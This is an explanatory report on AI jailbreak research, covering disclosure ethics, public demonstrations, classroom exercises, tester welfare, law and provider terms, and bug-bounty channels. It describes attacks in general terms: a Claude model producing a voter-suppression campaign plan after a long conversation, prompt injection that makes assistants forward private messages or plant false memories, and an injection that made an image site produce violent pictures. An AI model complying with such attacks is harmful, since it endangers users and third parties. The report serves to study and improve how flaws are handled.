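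Cases like these also give researchers a reason to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that some dissatisfied researchers publish flaws to force a quick fix, while others do it for attention or revenge. The traditional compromise in software security is to give the company a few months before publishing.

That compromise is harder to apply to dangerous jailbreaks. When a software company ignores a flaw, publication at least lets its customers stop using the product. If a model can help someone make a weapon, the potential victims may never have used the model and can do nothing to protect themselves. For this kind of flaw, a researcher can put some pressure on the developer by telling the public that the jailbreak exists and how the developer responded, while keeping the method private.

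Kuszmar wants companies to slow deployment, become more transparent and support large-scale safety research before they integrate these models further into society. A weakness shared by many companies is a good reason for more research. The case for slower deployment depends on how much harm the models can do when their safeguards fail, which a jailbreak alone cannot show.

### What the public learns

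Jailbreaks can also teach people who don't read system cards what safeguards can and cannot do. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published in October 2026, less than two weeks before the US midterm elections, reported a test by the news site Transformer. After a long conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 produced an 11-page plan for a social media campaign to discourage Americans from voting. The plan proposed 135 convincing fake TikTok personas and another 3,000 accounts that would post up to 9,000 comments a day. It also named three target cities and estimated the campaign's risk of detection.

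The subject mattered to voters, and the detail makes the failure easy to understand. But the test does not show that the plan would have worked, or that it would have taught an experienced political operative anything. Opus 4.6 was also an old model by October. The headline refers to "Claude" in general, although the evidence is one successful conversation with one version.

Striking results get more attention than informative ones. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* describes a familiar cycle in which researchers attack a new model as soon as it comes out, and disputes over their claims follow. The first person to post a screenshot gets the most attention, whether or not anyone has checked the model's answer.

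Several early jailbreakers also questioned whether the offensive replies that attracted the most press coverage were the most harmful. One thought that a rude answer hardly mattered if only the person who asked for it saw it, but that tricking a social media bot into insulting other people did matter. About 100,000 people saw another interviewee's post of a rap song that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*.

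Public demonstrations are most useful when they include the failures. A reader learns more from "this worked twice in 50 attempts on an older model" than from a screenshot of the best result, although the screenshot attracts more attention.

### The limits researchers set

A researcher can replace a dangerous request with a harmless one. HackAPrompt's participants usually had to make the model print "I have been PWNED". The researchers who measured the jailbreak tax used ordinary maths and biology questions. Some early jailbreakers asked for absurd things, such as instructions for raising the dead.

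However, a stand-in may not test the safeguard in question. A model has no safety reason to refuse to print a silly phrase, so HackAPrompt measured whether people could override a developer's instructions and revealed little about refusal training. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* also raises the possibility that the fixed phrase influenced which strategies people used. A request that sounds dangerous but has a widely published answer is a better test of refusal, although getting the model to answer is weak evidence of uplift because the information was already available.

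Security researchers try to prove that they have access without using it for anything more. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes an example from ordinary hacking. In July 2026, the researchers used two software flaws to take over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, which gave them a route into OpenAI's private code. To prove this without reading anything sensitive, they had an employee's coding agent submit a proposed change to the company's main code repository.

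A jailbreaker can similarly end the conversation once the model has clearly begun to comply. This shows that the model failed to refuse, but not how good the full answer would have been, so a developer can more easily dismiss the report as minor.

Many researchers avoid producing dangerous instructions, and they have even stronger reasons not to test them. This limit is hard to follow when the aim is to show that a model will give such instructions. For example, the model had already written the chemical-weapon guidance by the time Barton-Cooper reported it. A specialist working under supervision can judge such an answer, but a person working alone has little reason to keep it or ask for more.

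One limit is to attack only one's own accounts and data. Most jailbreakers can observe it, but the OpenAI hackers could not, because they set out to prove that they could take over other people's accounts. One interviewee noticed that a website that generated illustrated children's stories was open to prompt injection. He did not attack it himself, but this did not prevent the harm, because he explained the attack to the person who had shown him the site, and that person used it to make the site produce pictures of beheadings.

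Researchers who publish a jailbreak have to decide whether to withhold the prompt, the model's answer or both. Li and colleagues published their prompts without the replies, which kept the dangerous information out of their dataset but still let attackers reuse the prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep both full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or an agreed period has passed. This is safer, but readers cannot reproduce the result.

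These limits reduce the risk of harm, but nearly all of them also weaken the evidence. Researchers should accept weaker evidence as the possible harm grows. Redacting a rude poem makes little sense, but a working method for getting weapons advice should go only to people who can fix the flaw it exploits or need to assess it.

### Pliny's choice to withhold a technique

Pliny the Liberator normally publishes openly. After sharing the Fable 5 examples that Anthropic disputes, he published what he described as the model's system prompt, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Anthropic has not confirmed that the prompt is authentic.

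In July, Pliny claimed to have found a universal technique but withheld it out of concern about model bans. The US government had just lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, had decided to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

The usual reason for withholding a jailbreak is that criminals might use it. Pliny worried instead that publication might lead to ordinary users losing access to a model, which was plausible after the suspension of Fable 5. But this is an uncomfortable reason for secrecy, because it encourages researchers to hide a flaw from officials precisely when officials might think it serious enough to act on.

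Withholding a technique also means that others cannot reproduce it and have to take much of the claim on trust. Secrecy leaves the weakness in place, and someone less careful may find it later. Demonstrating the technique privately to the developer or a government tester would let them check the claim and get the weakness fixed without publishing the method, but officials might still restrict the model.

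### What a class can do safely

A class can follow most of these limits if the teacher chooses the target carefully. Students can try to make a model print a specified phrase or reveal an invented password from its system prompt. This teaches them how prompt injection works and harms nobody if they succeed. Failed attempts may be some of the best teaching material, because students can see how often the same prompt gives different results.

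Giarrusso and colleagues built their taxonomy partly from master's students' attacks on a small model. The researchers did not measure what the students learned, but their study shows that a class can do useful work without attacking the most capable commercial product.

| Part of the exercise | Suitable for a class | Needs institutional oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A set phrase or an invented secret | Real requests about weapons or attacks |
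| Proof | The model breaks the agreed rule | An expert has to judge a dangerous answer |
| Accounts and data | Class accounts and invented people | Other people's accounts or private information |
| Model's abilities | Text only, or simulated email and files | Internet access or lowered safeguards |
| Publication | Examples that the teacher has checked | A serious flaw in a product people are using |

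The risk of testing an agent with internet access is easy to underestimate. A text-only model can produce something unpleasant, but an agent can affect people outside the classroom. After problems with outside cybersecurity tests, OpenAI announced a review of how it works with third-party testers. The review covers the agreed scope of a test, isolation from other systems, the handling of credentials, monitoring, the conditions for stopping, and requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. A university laboratory may be able to meet such requirements, but an ordinary class usually cannot.

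A provider's terms may prohibit the exercise even if the target is harmless, so a teacher should check them or use a small model that the school runs itself. Students also need to be able to leave the exercise without losing marks, because someone who is happy to extract a made-up password may not want to spend an hour trying to get a chatbot to produce abuse.

### The toll on testers

Professional testers often have to read abuse and write requests for it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that pretending to be a malicious person creates its own mental health risks and that employers should treat these as a workplace safety issue. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) says a good tester needs an "antagonistic imagination", since the job involves thinking of the worst things someone might ask for. Even ordinary tests can turn unpleasant. When one early jailbreaker tested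 a counselling model by telling it about some everyday problems, it suggested that he kill himself.

There is little direct evidence of how often the work causes lasting harm. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* found few empirical studies in 2024, and *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) still describes psychological research on red-teamers as limited. Most of the concern is based on research on content moderators, who review disturbing posts for online platforms. Moderators who see child sexual abuse material can develop symptoms resembling post-traumatic stress disorder at levels comparable to those of emergency responders.

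*I've Seen Enough* (2025) studied two groups of moderators, an international group who worked for contractors and a group in the United States. It compared the United States group with people who did technical support or data labelling. It reports possible effects on the moderators' mental health, but it did not assess anyone before they started the job, so some of the difference may have existed already. It suggests that red-teamers could face similar risks from repeated exposure, pressure at work and poor support.

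The comparison with moderators is reasonable but imperfect. A tester usually knows what kind of reply to expect and can stop the conversation, while a moderator may have no warning of what the next post contains. But the tester, unlike the moderator, has to invent the abuse. Either job could be worse, depending on the material and the hours.

The risk may be greater for people whose own group is the subject of the abuse. Companies have good reason to involve them, because they may recognise stereotypes that other testers miss. But these testers have to provoke a model into insulting people like themselves. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* warns that companies could take a community's knowledge without giving its members enough protection or recognition.

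Employers can start by telling testers what they are likely to see. *Locating Risk* (2025) examines how task designers disclose risks to workers. Disclosure matters more as software takes over routine labelling and leaves people with a larger share of the disturbing material. A warning is useful only if the worker can refuse the task without losing pay or future work.

*I've Seen Enough* recommends extending moderators' protections to red-teamers, including changes to their workplace and software. An employer could limit the hours spent on the worst material, rotate people between subjects and pay for counselling. The software could blur images or hide a reply until the tester chooses to read it. Testing with harmless stand-ins, such as whether a model will print a set phrase, also spares testers from reading violent answers.

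These measures are easiest to provide for employees. Contractors may move between companies, each of which knows about only part of their exposure, and a hobbyist attacking chatbots at home has no employer to limit their hours or pay for counselling.

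## What do the law and providers' terms allow?

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot at home is probably breaking the provider's terms, which users accept when they open an account and which generally forbid bypassing the safeguards. The provider can respond by closing the account or, in principle, by suing. Whether the user has also committed a crime depends partly on whose data the attack reaches and what the model produces.

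### What users agree to

The main rules for commercial chatbots are in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). Grok's developer, formerly xAI, calls itself SpaceXSI in that last document. A Google support page, also titled *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, describes how Google enforces its policy.

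| Company | What the terms forbid | Exceptions | Stated penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing safeguards | Case-by-case approval for specific partners | Loss of access or other penalties, with an appeal |
| Anthropic | Intentionally bypassing guardrails, including by jailbreaking or prompt injection | Prior authorisation | Anything from a warning to termination |
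| Google | Circumventing safety filters | Possible for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or for a large public benefit | Notice first, then restrictions after repeated violations, with an appeal |
| SpaceXSI | Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection | Members of an official red team, or written consent | Up to suspension or termination |

None of the four providers gives researchers a general right to test safeguards without asking permission. Google comes closest by saying it "may" make exceptions, but its policy doesn't explain how to get one in advance. Its penalties can also be broader than the others', because it may restrict a user's whole Google account, not just their access to Gemini.

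OpenAI allows research, evaluation and benchmarking that follow its other rules. A researcher can therefore measure how well a model answers ordinary questions, but needs approval for a test that gets past the safeguards. Approval covers only the partner, use and conditions that OpenAI has agreed to. SpaceXSI now requires written consent, whereas an earlier version of its policy, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, accepted the company's "official blessing".

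Anthropic lets some users apply for adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences. This helps people whose legitimate work the classifiers block, but it does not give them permission to jailbreak the model. Anthropic also forbids using Claude to circumvent the guardrails of other services, so someone who asks Claude to reword a jailbreak aimed at Gemini may break both Anthropic's and Google's rules.

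Anyone can download a Llama model and attack it on their own computer, where there is no account to suspend, although Meta's licence still applies. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reports in *Platform Access Suspension and Termination* that Meta can suspend developers who use the hosted version if it reasonably believes they have broken its rules. The site also quotes a clause that reserves Meta's right to sue over efforts to abuse its services.

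### Suspensions in practice

Account suspension is the penalty researchers have actually encountered. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper omits most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, which makes it hard to judge whether the suspensions were fair. In the case it does describe, an artist investigated whether the image generator Midjourney copied existing work, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation.

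Losing an account can also stop a researcher's other work. Longpre and colleagues estimate that repeated suspensions without refunds cost hundreds of dollars, and replacing an account is difficult when a company also blocks the user's credit card and email address. Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through another account.

Nobody has published a figure for how often providers ban researchers' accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but that total covers violations of every kind. Longpre and colleagues found OpenAI's enforcement "often lax", but they drew on conversations with people who had chosen to do this research, so they would have missed anyone the terms had deterred.

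Anthropic's newer rule against abusing its models mostly does not affect testers. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a ban, effective November 12, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards the models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the company said that the ban does not apply to model testing. Someone who insults Claude at length to study its replies is therefore not breaking this rule, but still needs authorisation to try to get past the safeguards.

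### When is a prompt hacking?

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that Congress had in mind a skilled criminal who breaks into computer files. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) breaks one of the Act's central offences into three parts: a person accesses a protected computer, does so without authorisation or by exceeding it, and obtains information. Violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, and companies can also sue under the Act. It has no exemption for research.

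For years, many courts read "exceeding authorised access" broadly. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) describes how website owners used the Act against people who were allowed to visit a site but had broken its terms of service. Under that reading, almost any jailbreak of a commercial chatbot could have counted as hacking.

The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he was not allowed to use it for that purpose.

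That holding is settled law, but how it applies to jailbreaks is still a matter of opinion. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* takes *Van Buren* to mean that someone who may lawfully use a service does not violate the CFAA by misusing it. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) quotes similar guidance for researchers who use credentials issued to them, but still calls attacks on AI "a significant open question". Kendra Albert, Jonathon Penney and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar address this question in *Ignore Safety Directions: Violate the CFAA?* (2024).

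It is hard to say how the Act applies to prompt attacks because it mainly covers access and damage. A password clearly controls access, while refusal training is a technical barrier that limits what the model writes, not which files the user can open. The Court in *Van Buren* did not say that only technical barriers count, so there is some room to argue that a provider's written rules matter too.

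Another part of the Act applies even to people with full access. It covers anyone who knowingly sends a program, information, code or command and by doing so intentionally causes damage. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) explains that damage includes "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data or a system. A prompt is information the user sends, but a jailbreak in an ordinary chat leaves the model unchanged for everyone else, so a prosecutor would have to argue that an unwanted reply is itself an impairment. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) made a similar argument about one attack that altered a system's output, but acknowledged that such attacks fit the law's definitions poorly.

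There is a much stronger case that indirect prompt injection is hacking. If a planted email makes a stranger's assistant forward private messages, the attacker has obtained data they had no right to see. Planting a false memory in someone else's assistant also looks more like damage than getting a rude answer in one's own chat does. Researchers who attack only their own accounts and data avoid both problems. Someone who returns under a new account after a ban is in a weaker position because they can no longer rely on having valid access.

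Since May 2022, Justice Department policy has been that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. To qualify, the researcher must be testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, try to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve security or safety. The policy offers meaningful protection against federal prosecution, but it does not change the law or stop a company from suing. It also may not cover a jailbreak that produces hateful or misleading text, since such output is not obviously a security flaw.

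Companies can describe prompting as hacking when it serves their interests. Longpre and colleagues point out that OpenAI described *The New York Times*'s tests of ChatGPT this way in its copyright dispute with the newspaper. OpenAI's description was an argument in a lawsuit, so it does not establish what the law is.

### The refused copyright exemption

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law, poses a separate risk. Section 1201 bans people from breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, and a provider could argue that its safeguards are such a lock. The Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years, and researchers asked for one that would let them study bias and other flaws in generative AI.

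The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress followed that advice. The Office's main reason was that the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201, so an exemption would not remove them. This is persuasive on account suspensions, because a company can close an account whatever copyright law allows. But an exemption could still have reassured researchers who feared a lawsuit. The refusal was not a ruling that jailbreaking breaks copyright law.

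### The United Kingdom

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer to access programs or data knowing that one has no authority to do so. Authority depends on the consent of whoever controls that kind of access. A ChatGPT account holder clearly has consent to chat, but it is less clear whether that consent covers a jailbreak that the terms forbid, and the US ruling in *Van Buren* does not bind British courts.

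Security professionals have long criticised the 1990 Act for having no specific defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was working on one for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities and meet certain safeguards. If the defence covers only conventional security flaws, then, like the American policy, it may not protect people who test models for harmful content.

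### Outputs that are illegal to produce

A successful test is itself an offence if it produces certain kinds of material. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly prompting a model for some content can be illegal in some jurisdictions, even for red teaming, particularly with image and video generators. Child sexual abuse imagery is the clearest example. British law prohibits making such images, including realistic AI-generated ones, so a tester who gets a model to produce one has made an illegal image.

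A provider's permission does not solve this, because a company can give up its own right to sue but cannot waive criminal law. OpenAI and SpaceXSI both report suspected abuse material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Anthropic reports it to the relevant authorities. An unauthorised tester may look the same as any other offender in the logs.

The law also made it difficult for developers and child-protection groups to check whether safeguards worked. In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorise testers, including AI developers and organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation. They could test whether a model can produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who have not consented. A private individual who ran the same test without authorisation would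 still be committing an offence, however good the reason.

### A safe harbor for researchers

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary promises to people who test their models in good faith. Under a **legal safe harbor**, a company would not sue them under the CFAA or section 1201 and would waive the terms that forbid the research. Under a **technical safe harbor**, it would try not to penalise their accounts, and would offer an appeal and restore access if it suspended someone by mistake.

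In return, researchers would have to test only the systems covered, report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and leave other people's data alone. They would also have to keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) took the idea to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, noting that Congress encourages such protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

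Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals would gain nothing by claiming to be researchers, because the protection depends on conduct, which a company or court can examine afterwards. Someone who breaks the law or ignores the reporting rules loses the protection.

This reply works well for lawsuits, which happen after the conduct, but less well for account suspensions. A company has to decide during the conversation whether to block an account, when a tester's requests may be identical to an attacker's. If the company waits until it has examined the conduct, an attacker may already have the answer.

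Longpre and colleagues recognise the difficulty and suggest that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse through their access keys. That would help academics more than hobbyists without an institution, who would have to rely on the appeals process. For requests about weapons, advance approval is the safer choice even though it excludes some capable people.

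In 2024, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbors for conventional security research, but each company reserved the sole right to decide what counted as good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered this the most important point to change, because otherwise a company could withdraw its protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it.

In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety. The scope was still ambiguous, and OpenAI now bans unsolicited safety testing, which makes it harder for researchers to know what they may do without asking.

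The bug bounty company HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms and support researchers if someone else pursues a claim over authorised work. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne meant the safe harbor to build on the Justice Department's policy.

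The HackerOne text covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. A shop that runs its chatbot on Claude could promise not to sue a tester, but could not waive Anthropic's rules. HackerOne's announcement listed Anthropic as a customer but named no AI developer that had adopted the standard.

Legal protection was still patchy in August 2026, when Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that existing safe harbors might not clearly protect jailbreakers. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI all excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted some through bounties, but under confidentiality agreements. For most independent researchers, the safest course is still to get written permission that names the model and the kind of test, though this covers only what the company has the power to allow.

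## Where can a jailbreak be reported, and on what conditions?

Jailbreaks are harder to report than flaws in an AI company's website, which people can usually report through a public programme, possibly for a reward. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies' paid programmes accept only approved applicants, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep their findings secret.

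### The channels in late 2026

The largest rewards are for universal jailbreaks in biology. In July 2026 OpenAI turned its biology bounty into an ongoing programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The previous round, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), required testers to find a single prompt that got answers to all five of OpenAI's biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI promised the full reward only to the first person to do this, but could choose to pay smaller amounts for partial success.

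Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past its Constitutional Classifiers. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, testers get free access to the company's most advanced model, with its classifiers on, and a set of harmful biology questions to use as targets. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, the top reward in Anthropic's earlier programmes was $15,000 in August 2024 and $25,000 in May 2025.

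Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both bounties as covering CBRN weapons, but the companies' own terms focus on biology. Someone whose jailbreak produced only chemical-weapon instructions might not qualify for either reward.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has much looser terms than the biology bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that it pays nothing, but anyone can submit without an NDA. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the looser terms to outside pressure, since Anthropic badly needed to show that it could handle cyber reports. The timing supports them, as Anthropic announced the programme on the day the US government lifted its controls on the model. Safety is also a reason for the difference, because defenders can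 use published cyber findings to repair software, while published biology findings help them much less.

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI does accept reports of indirect prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent, provided the attack works at least half the time.

Google's reward programme for AI flaws also excludes jailbreaks, as SecurityWeek reports, although the company encourages people to report them in other ways. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, pays for reports of security flaws in its products. In early 2026 it offered up to $20,000 for the most serious flaws but directed jailbreak reports to a separate email address. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Meta excludes jailbreaks too.

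| Developer and channel | Jailbreaks covered | Who may report | Reward | Confidentiality and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000, possibly less for partial success | NDA |
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Universal, biology | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | NDA that still applies after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No NDA; researchers agree the timing of publication |
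| Anthropic, email | Any | Anyone | None offered | No separate terms for jailbreaks |
| Google, feedback in its products | Any harmful content | Any user | None | Google asks for reasonable notice before publication |
| SpaceXAI, email | Any | Anyone | None offered | No separate terms for jailbreaks |
| Meta | Excluded from its disclosure programme | | | |

Anthropic's May 2026 security policy gave an email address for jailbreaks, different from the one in an earlier version of its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page linked to a form for universal jailbreaks in biology. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem, at least for Anthropic, when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to disclose a CBRN jailbreak safely to developers.

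But these routes may not be safe for the person reporting. An unauthorised tester who uses one admits breaching the company's usage policy. Anthropic's promise not to sue applies to research that follows its security policy, which excludes jailbreaks.

Pay is a smaller problem for the few people who qualify. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional software flaws (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). However, its usual maximum base reward for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT is $30,000, which is less than it offers for a universal biology jailbreak.

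### Reports that went unanswered

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's address for model safety. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI tells people who report safety problems, "We take every report seriously," but he got only the automated reply.

This is Barton-Cooper's own account of a single case, and xAI may have fixed the flaw without telling him. But he could not tell whether anyone had read his report, so he could not judge whether the flaw was still dangerous. A short reply from staff would have helped, even without a reward or an agreement on severity.

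A researcher makes a similar complaint about Anthropic in *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude*, after reporting a flaw through four of the company's channels. Anthropic classified the report as "feedback and thoughtful suggestions" in one reply and forwarded it to an unnamed security team in another. The researcher heard nothing from the address for jailbreak reports in 94 days. Nobody has confirmed this account, and it is unclear how serious the flaw was.

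Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company's records of its models' risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew some of its support. The testimony shows that at least one developer cares about liability, but it is little evidence of why xAI did not answer. Silence may also be a weak legal defence, since an automated reply is evidence that the report arrived.

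Google offers feedback buttons instead of a dedicated channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can mark a reply as unsafe but gets no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. On a separate form for legal complaints, Google warns that it may take no action. Neither option lets a researcher explain how a jailbreak works, which Google would need to know to block other uses of it.

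Google could keep the technical details that these tools record and still let researchers describe their methods and receive a reply.

Personal contacts can make up for a poor reporting channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have often had to approach someone on the right team directly to get attention for a finding. Gleave knows people to ask because he runs FAR.AI, but a hobbyist who finds an equally serious jailbreak probably does not.

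### Secrecy and grading

Anthropic's NDA lets participants disclose that the bounty exists and that they take part in it. They need the company's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed, or any details of the classifiers. Anthropic may use and publish the data that testers submit indefinitely. OpenAI's agreement for the GPT-5.5 round covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

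Some of this secrecy is necessary. Anthropic could hardly give testers its harmful questions if the testers were free to post them, and a newly reported jailbreak is dangerous until the company can block it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept both points. They object mainly to permanent secrecy and to the lack of clear permission to warn other developers.

Anthropic treats other kinds of flaw differently. Its policy on flaws in its own software supports researchers' right to publish and allows them to report similar flaws to other companies. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, which covers flaws it finds in other organisations' software, Anthropic normally aims to publish details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, though the release of a patch can change the date.

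Someone can reword an old jailbreak prompt to get round a fix. This gives the company a good reason to keep the prompt secret for longer, but a much weaker reason to stop a tester from revealing, after a fix, that a universal jailbreak existed and how long the company took to block it.

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company what is wrong with it, especially when payment is uncertain. Commenters on the technology forum Hacker News made similar complaints about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, and one with relevant interests called the NDA "a lot to ask". It is unclear from a few comments how many skilled testers stay away, but those who do must choose between reporting through channels with few guarantees and publishing on social media.

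Developers also grade the reports. Anthropic decides at its "sole" discretion whether a jailbreak reveals enough harmful information, using an internal rubric that measures how detailed and accurate the answers are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives developers an incentive to grade reports low, because a successful universal jailbreak undermines their safety claims.

OpenAI's five-question challenge leaves somewhat less room for this, since a tester knows that the prompt must work on every question, but OpenAI still decides what counts as a successful answer. Neither company could safely publish a complete marking scheme for biology, because an attacker could use the correct answers to check a model's instructions. But they could publish the general standards and let an outside specialist hear appeals.

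### Why developers are reluctant to run open bounties

Google has given the fullest explanation for excluding jailbreaks. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives three reasons. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to assess. It is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid. There may be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, so fully fixing them may be impossible.

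The argument about impact works well for a rude reply that nobody else sees, but badly for weapons, because the possible victims are not in the conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic also limit what their bounties pay for by setting fixed questions and rewarding only techniques that work across them. This makes duplicates manageable enough to run a programme, though it does not eliminate them.

The supply of jailbreaks may well be endless, which is a reason not to promise to pay for all of them, but it does not justify ignoring a serious one. OpenAI made a related argument in 2024, when it told bounty hunters that model safety problems were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This argument, like Google's claim that repairs are slow, applies more to the underlying weakness than to a particular technique.

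Brown and Jaycox's strongest practical point is that a reported jailbreak can be hard to reproduce. Models give different replies to the same prompt, and small differences in version or settings can make a flaw disappear. By the repeated-attempt formula, an engineer who tries a jailbreak with a 1% success rate 100 times has about a 37% chance of never seeing it work, and might then reject a genuine report. OpenAI's requirement that prompt injections work at least half the time avoids most of this problem, but it also excludes less reliable attacks that would still harm many people if someone sent them widely.

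Paid programmes also attract weak reports. Anthropic reserves the right to close reports that are theoretical or written by AI, and it requires researchers to show that a software flaw can be exploited. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only produce bad language or information easily found with a search engine.

There is little public data on how serious the problem of low-quality reports is. Google received over 140 reports in the first year of its rewards for generative AI, and about one in six led a product team to take action. Brown and Jaycox say this was similar to the rate across Google's wider reward programme, so AI reports were no worse than others. But jailbreaks were out of scope, and a programme that paid for them might receive far more low-quality reports.

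Most of these objections concern payment, so they give a company little reason to refuse an unpaid channel in which someone confirms receipt, checks serious reports and tells the researcher the outcome. Google already accepts part of this approach for the flaws its programme covers. Brown and Jaycox describe its policy as "we buy bugs, not silence", meaning researchers can publish a flaw after giving the company time to fix it. They also planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to develop better ways to measure impact and recognise duplicates.

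### How software companies coordinate

In software security, CERT/CC has acted as an intermediary since 1988. A researcher can report a flaw to CERT/CC, which contacts the affected companies and helps them coordinate repairs. Everyone keeps the details private for a limited period, called an embargo. CERT/CC publishes an advisory once fixes are available, and no single company can suppress the finding indefinitely.

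This system suits jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, because the researcher has to report them only once. It would also have given Barton-Cooper someone to contact when xAI did not answer. But an intermediary cannot force a company to fix a jailbreak or maintain the fix. CERT/CC's notice about Inception informed the companies and the public, but it did not lead to a lasting fix if the later complaint that Inception still worked on Claude is accurate.

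Disclosing a biology jailbreak after an embargo ends is also more dangerous than disclosing most software flaws, because the potential victims have no update to install.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose allowing only the general description to be published when the embargo ends. They also want NDAs to permit disclosure to governments and other affected developers. This would preserve some pressure on the developer, though less than the threat to publish everything.

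### What has been proposed, and what is in use

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for year-round reporting programmes and published rubrics, and developers have already partly adopted these proposals. Both biology bounties now accept applications continuously. Anthropic released its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks in July, and the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar one in November, but neither company with a biology bounty has published an equivalent for biology.

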